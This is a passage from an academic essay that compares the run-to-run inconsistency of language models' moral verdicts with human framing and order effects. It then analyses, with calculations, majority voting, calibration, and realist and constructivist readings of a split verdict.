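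People rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Reading another scenario first moved the average from mildly good to mildly bad. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, as in an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*.

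Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the order effect. They made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but order affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when diverting came first, and 56% did so when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the shift was from 42% to 52%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that specialists are less affected by order.

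Wording had an even larger effect in another part of the study. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some victims of a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that it could be rational to choose differently when the wording changes. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the certain option better in the first wording and worse in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that each wording should then have the same effect whenever it appears. But preferences moved closer to an even split when people had just seen a similar problem in the other wording.

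In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) used published experiments to estimate how many moral judgments depend on framing. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect when he sells a used car, and people judge whether it is worse to do this to a friend than to a stranger. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% said it was worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She infers that order determined the judgment for 22% of people and made no difference for the other 78%. Across the experiments that found an effect, an average of 80% of judgments were unaffected.

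Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability is probably enough to justify a moral intuition unless there is reason to doubt it. She also notes that the average could mean either that everyone is open to influence on a fifth of occasions or that a fifth of people are open to influence every time.

Her estimate assumes that a wording pushes everyone the same way. If it moved 30 people in 100 from "right" to "wrong" and 10 the other way, the group result would change by only 20 percentage points, although 40 judgments depended on the wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore argue that comparing separate groups can't show the true extent of framing effects. They instead tested the same people under both wordings and concluded that the evidence against some moral judgments is stronger than it had appeared. But some people would have changed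 their verdict even if the researchers had repeated the question with the same wording, so not every reversal in this design is a framing effect.

Other features of Demaree-Cotton's method push the estimate in different directions. She averaged only the experiments that found a significant effect, which overstates the effect of framing. She also left out studies that asked people to choose an action without asking for a moral judgment, where the effects tend to be larger. And people may give the same verdict after a change of wording but hold it less strongly. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that philosophers should take this into account when they rely on intuitions.

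People's moral verdicts also depend on how the question is asked. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged cases separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they judged the same two cases side by side, the ranking reversed. This resembles the protocol effects in models, where asking for reasons first or moving the instructions changed over a fifth of verdicts. However, a side-by-side comparison gives people something to reason with, so the second ranking may be better than the first.

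### Occasion noise

Psychologists have a name for variation that remains when the judge and the case are the same. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it occasion noise. They distinguish it from level noise, which arises because some judges are harsher than others on average, and from stable pattern noise, which arises because each judge is consistently harsher on some kinds of case than colleagues are. The three add up as squares:

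total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

A model's run-to-run variation corresponds to occasion noise, and disagreement between different companies' models corresponds to the other two terms. On the Reddit dilemmas, pairs of different models disagreed about 29% of the time, far more often than runs of the same model did. Kahneman and colleagues likewise think occasion noise is usually the smaller part of disagreement among human professionals.

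It is hard to measure how often judges reverse their own verdicts in real courts, because a judge seldom decides the same case twice. The best-known evidence is indirect. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who presided over parole boards. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during a session and returned to about 65% after a food break.

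If hunger or fatigue caused the decline, a prisoner's freedom depended partly on his place in the queue. But the study can't be used to estimate how often judges would reverse themselves, because the order of cases wasn't random. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to lose, usually came at the end of a session, so the decline may reflect weaker cases as well as tired judges.

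### Putting people and models on the same footing

Two runs of the same model on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit dilemmas disagreed about 2.6% to 8.9% of the time, depending on the model. People in the dilemma study changed their verdicts 14% of the time if only reversals count, or about 25% if changes to or from "neither" also count. The 25% figure is the closer comparison because the models also had labels for blaming no one and for giving no verdict.

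People look less steady on either count, but running the models at a temperature of 0.4 could account for the whole difference. How much disagreement the low temperature hid depends on how evenly a model's verdicts split in each case. If all of the steadiest model's 2.6% came from a few evenly split cases, the rate at T = 1 would also be 2.6%, because temperature doesn't affect an even split. If every case instead had the same split of about 99 to 1, each would be about 85 to 15 at T = 1, and two runs would disagree 26% of the time. For the least steady model, the same calculation gives a range of 9% to 35%. These limits assume two labels and a verdict given before any reasoning. The human reversal rate of 14% falls inside both ranges, and no one knows which temperature would make the comparison with people fair.

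The cases also differ, because most posts on the Reddit forum describe quarrels in which one side is fairly clearly to blame, while sacrificial dilemmas have no comfortable answer. Pfeffer and colleagues ran each dilemma 1,000 times at the default settings, which allows a comparison on similar cases. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the trolley problem in 41.5% of runs and "no" in 30.7%, so two runs would give opposite answers about 25% of the time (2 × 0.415 × 0.307). The closest dilemma in the human data is the gas dilemma, which also involves diverting a threat from five people to one.

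| Chance that two answers take opposite sides | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the threat | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 10% | 0% | 16% |

Each model was steadier than people on one dilemma and less steady on the other. The prompts were only a few words long, and the models often refused or gave no clear answer, so small differences mean little. Still, given the table, it is hard to claim that either people or models are steadier in general.

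Results on finer scales are similar. People changed 49% of their seven-point ratings after one week and 43% after the next. On the seven-point questions in the healthcare study by Hosseini and colleagues, the typical model configuration gave its most common rating 63% to 73% of the time. If that held for each scenario, two sessions would give different ratings at least 39% to 47% of the time. On these figures, the models no longer appear more consistent than people, although the healthcare questions were about patients' responsibility rather than killing.

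The human figures may also make people look steadier than their judgment is, because a participant who recognizes a story may repeat her earlier rating from memory or to appear consistent. Careless answers have the opposite effect. Neither memory nor carelessness affects separate runs of a model. Even the model retests that most closely resemble the human design vary too much to show how models compare with people: Claude Haiku changed 2.5% of its answers after four weeks, and Luna changed 14.4% within two weeks.

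### Whether the model's inconsistency differs in kind

Even if people and models reverse their verdicts at similar rates, the reversals could differ in kind. One possible difference is that a model has no memory of its other runs. When the friend says "not wrong" a week after saying "wrong", she reverses her own judgment and owes an explanation, whereas a run of the model has no earlier judgment to reverse.

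But people forget their verdicts too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to remember their first verdicts, and still counted the reversals as instability. If a judge with severe amnesia ruled one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, on identical facts, nobody would blame her for failing to explain the change, but her verdicts would still conflict and people wouldn't trust them. A model's lack of memory also depends on how a company deploys it. If the company stored the first verdict and included it in later prompts, the model could take it into account.

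Unlike a person, who can state only one verdict at a time, a model can contradict itself at a single moment. Two employees may send it the same prompt in the same second and receive opposite answers, so a change of mind cannot explain the difference.

The experiments on order suggest that people come closer to this variability than they appear to. A philosopher who calls diverting the boxcar bad after reading the pushing case might have called it good if she had read the boxcar case first. Demaree-Cotton calls a process like this modally inconsistent, meaning that the judgment someone forms conflicts with the one she would have formed if something irrelevant had been different. The philosopher has both tendencies at once but gives only one answer, whereas a model gives both answers, each to different people who act on them. This matters in practice because two colleagues can each leave with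 advice the other would reject. But the model may differ from the philosopher as a judge only in that it can speak to many people at once.

The role of chance seems to be a deeper difference between models and people. A pseudo-random number can determine whether the model calls the employee's silence wrong, even though that number has nothing to do with honesty, tact or her duties. When people waver, the cause is at least something about them, such as a change of mood or a fresh memory of being let down by a colleague.

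Many of those causes are just as irrelevant to the case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list tiredness, drunkenness and a smelly trash can near the computer as things that might have changed their participants' verdicts, though they cite conflicting results on each. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on priming, in which faint cues supposedly steer judgment, has had serious replication failures, while framing effects have held up well. The better evidence therefore concerns the order and wording of questions. In their survey, Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomly assigned which boxcar case each philosopher saw first, and the order influenced the ratings. Chance therefore determined some of those verdicts too, although it did so through the philosophers' comparison of one case with another.

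Chance also only partly explains a model's answer. The random draw decides which verdict a particular run gives, but training and the prompt determine the scores that make "wrong" more likely than "not wrong". A person may work similarly. Kahneman and colleagues attribute some occasion noise to variability in the brain itself, with no outside trigger. A user can turn off most of the randomness in a model, though not in a friend, but this hides a split between verdicts without resolving it.

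Another proposal focuses on how people expect one another to repair inconsistency. If the employee reminds her friend of last week's answer, the friend can admit the conflict, reconsider and settle on a view that guides what she says next time. A run ends with its answer and includes no information about other runs that gave a conflicting one.

People seem to use this ability rarely. More than half of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed at least one verdict, but only 16.2% reported that thought or discussion had changed their mind about anything. Those who had reversed a verdict were also the most likely to reverse again. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the wish to be consistent can itself make verdicts depend on the order of the cases, because people who have just rated the pushing case match their rating of the diverting case to it. The two ratings are then consistent,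 but they might have been different if the cases had come in the other order.

A model can also examine a conflict if someone puts both answers into one conversation and asks it to choose between them. But its decision affects only that conversation, whereas the friend's decision stays with her, at least for a while. The next employee who sends the original prompt still faces a 70/30 split unless the company retrains the model or changes its instructions. This is the most substantial of the proposed differences because it concerns whether a judge can bind its own later judgments. However, it is a difference in the usual consequences of inconsistency, not in what makes the two verdicts conflict.

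The last possible difference between models and people is that a model's distribution of verdicts can be measured. Anyone can send the prompt 100 times and count the answers, and some systems provide the probabilities directly. This wouldn't work with a person. Even ten sessions in two weeks is a lot to ask, and someone asked 100 times would remember the question, get tired of it and perhaps start repeating the same answer to finish sooner.

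This could mean that only models have verdict distributions, while people have views that they sometimes revise. A few answers per person can't rule that out. A 14% reversal rate would result if everyone's verdicts were draws from a split of about 92 to 8, but also if 14% of people sincerely changed their minds. An estimated one in three reversals was itself reversed, which suggests a mixture of the two. There is no such doubt about separate runs of an unchanged model, because the software computes the probabilities and then draws from them.

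People and models therefore differ partly in how easily someone else can check whether their verdicts vary. A friend whose verdict could easily have gone the other way may not know it, and the employee has no way to find out. She can check the model by sending it the same question a few dozen times, though she may not think to ask more than once.

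## How a moral realist would assess a distribution of verdicts

On the simplest realist view, the employee's silence was either wrong or not wrong before anyone asked a model about it. If it was wrong, 30 of the 100 verdicts are false, and if it was not, 70 are. The model's reliability on this case, meaning the share of its verdicts that are true, is therefore at most 70%.

This argument doesn't require knowing which verdict is true, so it also applies to published disagreement rates. When two runs disagree, at least one is mistaken, so the error rate is at least half the pairwise disagreement rate. Two runs of the same model disagreed about 2.6% to 8.9% of the time on the Reddit dilemmas, depending on the model. If every available label is a claim that can be false, the models' error rates were at least half that, or about 1.3% to 4.5%. Different companies' models disagreed about 29% of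 the time, so their average error rate was at least about 14.5%. The people who reversed 14% of their verdicts in a week were wrong at least 7% of the time.

These are minimum numbers of false verdicts, and low disagreement doesn't limit how many verdicts can be false. If the silence was wrong, a model that answers "not wrong" in all 100 runs is mistaken every time. Making a model more stable can also make it less reliable. If the silence was not wrong, the 70/30 model's 30 "not wrong" verdicts are the true ones, and lowering the temperature to 0.1 removes nearly all of them.

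Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that when two judgments are incompatible and there is no independent way to tell which is correct, nobody can tell which to trust, if either. A distribution might help, because it shows which verdict the model gives more often. This matters to a realist only if the more frequent verdict is also more likely to be true.

### The split as a degree of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a credence. Perhaps the model has something like a credence of 0.7 that the silence was wrong, and its verdicts across runs reflect it indirectly. This would be like a weather forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely telling 70% of callers "rain" and the rest "dry".

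This reading is useful only if the frequencies are calibrated, meaning that across all the cases where the model splits 70/30, the majority verdict is true in 70%. If they are, a randomly drawn verdict in these cases is true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a service that always gave the majority verdict would be right 70% of the time.

The service could also report the credence itself. To compare that with a flat verdict, let 1 stand for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong", and let the error be the squared distance between the answer and the truth. An answer of 0.7 has an error of 0.09 if the silence was wrong and 0.49 if it was not, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

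| What the user receives | Chance that a flat verdict is true | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly drawn verdict | 58% | 0.42 |
| The majority verdict every time | 70% | 0.30 |
| A credence of 0.7 that the silence was wrong | no flat verdict | 0.21 |

The expected error of reporting q is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest when q is 0.7. The 0.42 in the first row is also the pairwise disagreement between runs, because a random verdict from a calibrated model matches the truth exactly as often as it matches the verdict from another run.

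A user who gets a random verdict instead of the majority one loses (2p − 1)(1 − p), where p is the majority share. The loss is zero when the runs are unanimous or evenly divided, and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split 75/25. The employee's case, at 12 points, is close to the maximum.

A realist who accepts the credence reading objects to giving each user a flat verdict with no sign of the uncertainty behind it, but not to the uncertainty itself, which may be the right response to a hard question. The company could fix this by running the prompt many times and reporting the share of runs that gave each verdict, provided that those shares are calibrated.

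### Whether frequency tracks confidence

There are good reasons to doubt that the share of runs returning a verdict measures the model's confidence in it. A change of temperature or label order can move the share without giving the model any evidence about the case. If the case sets honesty against tact and the model reasons before answering, the share may reflect how often its text happens to start with honesty, which is a poor measure of how much honesty matters there.

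Frequency is also only one possible sign of confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, and behavior such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly on another. The 70/30 model could claim to be 95% sure in every run, whichever verdict it gave.

Confident opinions are normally harder to shift, but this may be less true of models' moral verdicts. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) put models under social pressure, for instance by citing an authority or what most people think. Among answers the models had given a probability above 0.9, the rate of yielding, as the study measured it, was 41.2% for moral questions and 19.3% for factual ones. This analysis was exploratory, and a test across six models couldn't rule out chance. If the gap is real,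 a probability of 0.9 means something different for a moral verdict than for a factual one.

Even on factual questions, agreement between runs is weak evidence of truth. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, collected in sets of 50 runs. The rank correlation between a model's consistency and whether its majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the sets, and in 48% of those sets the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. These are 2025 models, and current ones answer such questions much better, but the comparison shows that one model can be more consistent than another without being right more often.

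Nobody can repeat this test directly on moral questions, because scoring the answers would require settling the questions first. Nearly everyone agrees on the answers to easy cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, but models are almost unanimous on those too, so they can't show how strongly a 70/30 split supports the majority verdict.

Researchers have compared models with human opinion instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) noted that existing calibration research dealt with facts, and measured how well models' probabilities matched human annotators' answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. For each dilemma, it ran each model once for every human judgment, then compared the share of runs that found the behavior acceptable with the share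 of commenters who did.

The human and model shares differed by 0.25 on average for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. They were close where people agreed, but the gap for GPT models rose to 0.34 where people split almost evenly. If people split 50/50, a gap of that size means that the model gives one verdict in about 84% of runs. Russo and colleagues found that this verdict was usually "acceptable". Some of the gap may come from their method, because people judged the original posts while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten.

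For a realist, the share of voters who call an act wrong is not the probability that it is wrong. 90% of a forum can be mistaken, and a model whose verdicts lean one way might be right even when the crowd is evenly divided. But an even split among people who have read the same story is some reason for doubt, and the models' verdict frequencies mostly don't reflect that doubt. A 70% rate of "wrong" verdicts describes the model, and without a record of moral truths to check it against, nobody can yet convert it into a probability that the silence was wrong.

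### What a majority of runs can establish

The theoretical case for taking the majority verdict of many runs comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' chances of being right are independent. Then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1.

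Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. With 101 such voters, the probability is over 99.99%. Condorcet's jury theorem suits a realist because it assumes that one option is correct regardless of the vote.

Applied to runs of a model, it would make the 70/30 split very strong evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how likely a majority is to be right once the votes are in. If each voter is right with probability p, and the majority leads by d votes, the probability is

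1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

A 70 to 30 vote for "wrong" has a lead of 40. Even if each run had only a 55% chance of being right, the formula would give a 99.97% probability that "wrong" is the true verdict. The same 100 answers that suggested a credence of 0.7 would then justify near certainty.

That conclusion assumes that each run is a separate piece of evidence about the silence. Runs don't influence one another, but that doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the same inference for human voters, because shared evidence and ways of thinking push many votes in one direction. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the facts of the case to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a trial, the testimony is a later common cause. If a witness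 lies convincingly, a thousand jurors who hear the lie are little more likely to reach the right verdict than twelve.

Runs of one model share more than jurors do, since they have the same prompt and weights. Additional runs provide information about how the model responds to that prompt, but not about whether the training that shaped the response was sound.

Suppose a model judges 100 cases. It gives the true verdict in 80% of runs on 80 of them, but in only 30% of runs on the other 20, perhaps because it learned a bad assumption about those cases in training.

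| Runs in each vote | True verdicts on the 80 cases | True verdicts on the 20 cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| 13 | 99% | 6% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A single run is right 70% of the time on average. Voting raises this to 80%, not close to 100% as Condorcet's theorem would lead a developer to expect, because it removes the random spread but not the bias. The overall score even falls slightly after about 13 runs, because by then voting has little left to gain on the 80 cases and still eliminates the occasional true verdict on the other 20.

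*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, with unlimited votes, the majority's error rate equals the share of cases on which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, based on how tightly the group's vote share clusters. In the example, the group is worth at most 5.25 independent voters, however many runs a developer does.

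The same example shows that average calibration can be misleading. The majority verdict gets 80% of the runs in 80 cases, where it is always true, and 70% in the other 20, where it is always false. Its average share is therefore 78%, and it is true in 80% of cases, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated on average. A user whose case splits 70/30 should believe the minority verdict, but she could know this only if someone had checked the model's verdicts against the truth.

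Voting across runs also has an advantage in mathematics that it lacks for moral verdicts with only two labels. If 40% of runs give the right answer to a sum and the others scatter over dozens of wrong numbers, the right answer still wins. With two labels, all the mistaken runs give the same wrong answer, so a right answer given by 40% of runs loses.

Asking the model to reason first may reduce any advantage gained by taking a majority vote across runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two open models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons of model and question set. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and Althoubi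 found that the two effects roughly canceled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

Models with different weights can still make the same mistakes, so polling several of them doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority vote of nine AI judges was right on 72.0% of items, while a calculation that assumed independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The items were not moral questions, but nothing suggests that the errors of models trained on similar text would be more independent on moral questions.

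### Training that improves consistency alone

The arithmetic so far shows that verdicts could become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) gives an example of training that had this effect. The three Google DeepMind researchers started from the idea that a model that argues well will judge well. They took 156 moral conflicts from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both duties in each conflict. A small model, Gemma 4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters, wrote eight competing arguments about each conflict from an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded those it preferred.

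They tested the results on other material, including the 680 ambiguous scenarios from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

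After training, the order of the options had less than half as much effect, and the model's advice was much more direct. But the model sided with the narrator no less often, and it did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

The row on siding with the narrator arguably measures consistency too. The model tended to clear the narrator whichever party to the conflict told the story. If either party did something wrong, at least one of those verdicts is false, and the two contradict each other in a way that a test of option order would never detect. The fables provide clearer evidence about accuracy because each has a reference answer, although recognizing the moral of a fable is not quite the same skill as judging an act.

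Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt cut order flips further, to 2.1%, and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. Of the versions tested, this one was the least affected by the order of the options and the most likely to accept the user's framing.

The study covers one small model, with a single training run for each setup. It measured flips after reordering, not between identical runs. Because the model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, some of the original 14.3% was probably ordinary noise. Accuracy on the fables fell by only 3 points, so the result does not show that consistency training makes models worse in general, but it does show that a developer could halve a model's flip rate without making its verdicts more accurate.

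A model can also be stable because it responds too little to the particular case. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise and a man who steals a drug to save his wife. An AI judge sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and a statistical measure of consistency across dilemmas exceeded 0.90 for every model.

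Kasat and colleagues argue that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers and use the same style whatever the problem. A realist has reason to worry about this, because a reliable judge must give different answers when the moral facts differ. Giving the same verdict on every run doesn't show that a model is reliable, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is unreliable even though its readings are repeatable and some may be correct.

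But the study scored the style of the reasons, not the verdicts. Someone who had found the true moral principles would also appeal to them in every case, yet still reach different verdicts on theft and on promises. Some models also paired high-stage reasons with choices that fit a lower stage, which is more telling. In those models, the steady reasoning seems to have had limited influence on the verdict, so it is weak evidence that the verdict is sound.

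### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

Realists faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Many are moral intuitionists, who hold that some moral beliefs need no supporting argument because a person can simply see that, say, torturing someone for fun is wrong. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the week-apart dilemma study, has used evidence of framing effects to argue against intuitionism.

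His argument has roughly three steps. First, the order and wording of questions change many people's moral intuitions but don't affect whether an act is wrong, so anyone who knows the evidence should assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. Second, a person isn't justified in holding a belief from a class with a large probability of error without independent confirmation. Third, confirming a belief means inferring it from something else. He concludes that, for people who know about framing effects, no moral intuition is justified without inference.

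Critics have attacked the first step by disputing the size of the effect. Demaree-Cotton estimated that about 80% of moral judgments don't change with the framing. On a realist view, reliability is the share of judgments that are true, which could be higher or lower than 80%. Suppose that 20% of judgments depend on the framing and that people meet both framings equally often. One of the two framings then produces the true verdict, so half of those judgments are true. Framing effects therefore show only that at least 10% of all judgments are false, and it is debatable whether that is "large". The true error rate could be far higher, because the stable 80% may include any number of mistakes that framing experiments can't detect.

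In experiments that support the first step, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people both wordings. Another reply to that step is that some apparent framing effects occur because people misunderstand the question and answer the one they think the researcher meant. If so, their judgment about the act might be steadier than their answers.

One could also object to the step from the class of moral intuitions to the individual belief. Even if moral intuitions often go wrong, the intuition that torture is wrong belongs to a narrower class that hardly ever changes with framing, and a person can reasonably judge it by that class's record. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that someone who relies on this record is confirming her intuition by inference. He can accept that she is justified in condemning torture while denying that the intuition alone justifies her.

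That conclusion is easy to accept for an AI judge, since hardly anyone thinks a chatbot's verdict is self-evidently true. The employee who reads "wrong" on her screen is relying on testimony, so she needs some reason to trust the source. The concern about error rates still applies. If she knows that the model splits 70/30 on her case, she knows that at least 30% of its verdicts on that case are false. If she knows only that rewording a story flips some verdicts, she has a weaker reason for doubt. She can reduce that doubt by asking again in other words, although agreement would rule out only the mistakes that change with the wording.

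### Cases without a single answer

Realism doesn't require exactly one of the two verdicts to be true, although everything so far has assumed this. A realist can hold that moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks but still leave some questions open, because the reasons are tied, the values involved have no common scale, or the word "wrong" has vague boundaries.

These possibilities have different consequences for the 70/30 split. If two patients are tied because they are alike in every relevant way, "Patient A should get the kidney" and "Patient B should get the kidney" are both false, and a model that alternates between them clumsily reflects the balance. The employee's question, however, is whether her silence was wrong. If the reasons for speaking and for staying silent were exactly balanced, most people would conclude that either choice was permissible. In that case her silence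 was not wrong, and the 70 verdicts that it was wrong are false.

The same goes for values with no common scale. Perhaps honesty and tact can't be compared precisely, so that neither choice is better and the two aren't equally good either. A sign of this is that a small advantage to staying silent, such as sparing the colleague a slightly awkward meeting, would break an exact tie but need not decide between honesty and tact. If neither option is better, it is natural to say that she may choose either, and "not wrong" is again the true verdict.

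Vagueness provides a better defense of the split. Silence about the colleague's mistake is fine if the mistake costs a few cents and wrong if it costs a fortune, but it is hard to believe that a single cent marks the boundary. For costs in the middle, a realist may say that silence is neither definitely wrong nor definitely not wrong. If so, the answers no longer divide into a true group and a false group. Some philosophers of language insist that vague words do have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, one verdict is true, and the argument that at least 30 answers are false applies again.

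*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) is stricter about splits. It scores a model's decisiveness as 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that give one of two verdicts. Unanimous runs score 1, an even split scores 0, and the 70/30 case scores 0.16. The paper penalizes splits on the grounds that a choice close to a coin flip has no moral explanation. This criticism is fair when the case has an answer. In a borderline case, however, a model that answered "wrong" on every run would score 1 even though the moral facts are indefinite.

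The paper also varies a scenario by degrees and checks whether the verdicts change in only one direction. A similar test could help explain a split in verdicts. If the split is due to vagueness, the share of "wrong" verdicts should rise steadily as the colleague's mistake becomes more expensive, regardless of the order of the labels. If the share jumps around or depends on which label comes first, the split has a cause that is harder to defend. Even a steady rise would not establish that the moral boundary is vague, because a model's scores can change gradually even when the boundary is sharp.

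Majority voting is particularly unhelpful in borderline cases. With enough runs, it turns a 55/45 split into the same verdict almost every time, so every user gets a definite answer to a question that has none. Giving each user the verdict from one random run is no more accurate, because each of the 100 answers says flatly that the silence was wrong or that it was not, and in a borderline case both answers are too strong.

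The accurate answer would be that the case is borderline, and a reliable judge would give that answer in every run. So even these realists would not expect a perfect judge to split 70/30 if the prompt allowed the right answer. A prompt that offers only "wrong" and "not wrong" does not allow it. But offering more options may not be enough, since Dickerson and colleagues found that the models in their kidney study seldom expressed indecision even when they could.

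## How a constructivist would assess a distribution of verdicts

For a constructivist, the right verdict on the employee's silence is whatever a suitable reasoning procedure or a practical standpoint supports. The number of runs on each side doesn't settle which verdict is right, because 70 answers of "wrong" show only what one system produced.

The 70/30 split is therefore mainly evidence about the reasoning behind it. In some runs, the model may have applied the procedure badly, for instance by misreading the story or letting the order of the labels influence its verdict. If so, those runs should be discarded. The model may also have stopped before weighing everything that bears on the case, in which case it should keep reasoning. Or the procedure may leave both verdicts open even when the model follows it faultlessly, and then the model should stop giving unqualified answers.

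### Which judgments count

John Rawls, whose later work made constructivism prominent, described an early procedure of this kind in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He proposed collecting the moral judgments most likely to be sound, finding principles that would yield the same judgments if applied consistently, and using those principles to decide disputed cases.

He calls qualifying judgments "considered" and gives seven conditions for them. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the judgment and have nothing to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably not an especially difficult one. The judge must have inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle, since testing a principle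 with judgments it had produced would be circular. The judgment must also be stable.

Stability means that competent judges at other times and places have generally reached the same verdict on similar cases. If they decide "one way one day, and another the next", none of their judgments on those cases is a considered judgment. By that standard, none of the 100 answers qualifies, including the 70 in the majority. Rawls thinks it unreasonable to be confident that a judgment is correct when competent people disagree about it.

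Dropping a judgment means only that nobody can use it to support a principle, not that the judgment is false. Principles drawn from stable judgments can still decide the unstable case, and Rawls counts it in a principle's favor that it resolves existing perplexities. Suppose the model nearly always answers that an employee must speak up when a mistake will cost a client money, and that she need not mention a misspelled word in an old memo. A principle that explains both answers might also settle the silent employee's case.

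Rawls sets no numerical threshold for stability, and a developer could make verdicts look stable by lowering the model's sampling temperature. But Rawls wants agreement among many competent judges, partly because individual biases tend to cancel out across many people and many kinds of case, which won't happen with a bias that every copy of a model shares.

The other conditions exclude many verdicts. All 100 answers could sound certain and still fail the test of stability. The employee's case and the trolley problem are hypothetical, so verdicts on them don't qualify. The Reddit dilemmas are real conflicts, but the models read only the narrator's side. By these standards, few of the models' verdicts in the experiments count as considered judgments, even if they were stable, and the same is true of people's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas.

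A split in its verdicts doesn't make the model an incompetent judge, however. Rawls defines competence by traits such as knowledge, open-mindedness and a sympathetic grasp of other people's interests, not by the verdicts someone reaches. Defining it by verdicts would have made his appeal to competent judges in support of his principles circular.

A realist could accept all of this as a good way to discover moral facts. Rawls wrote in 1951 that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether a reasonable method exists, not on whether there are "ideal value entities". Constructivists go further and hold that there are no independent moral facts for the method to discover.

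### Whether the runs finished the reasoning

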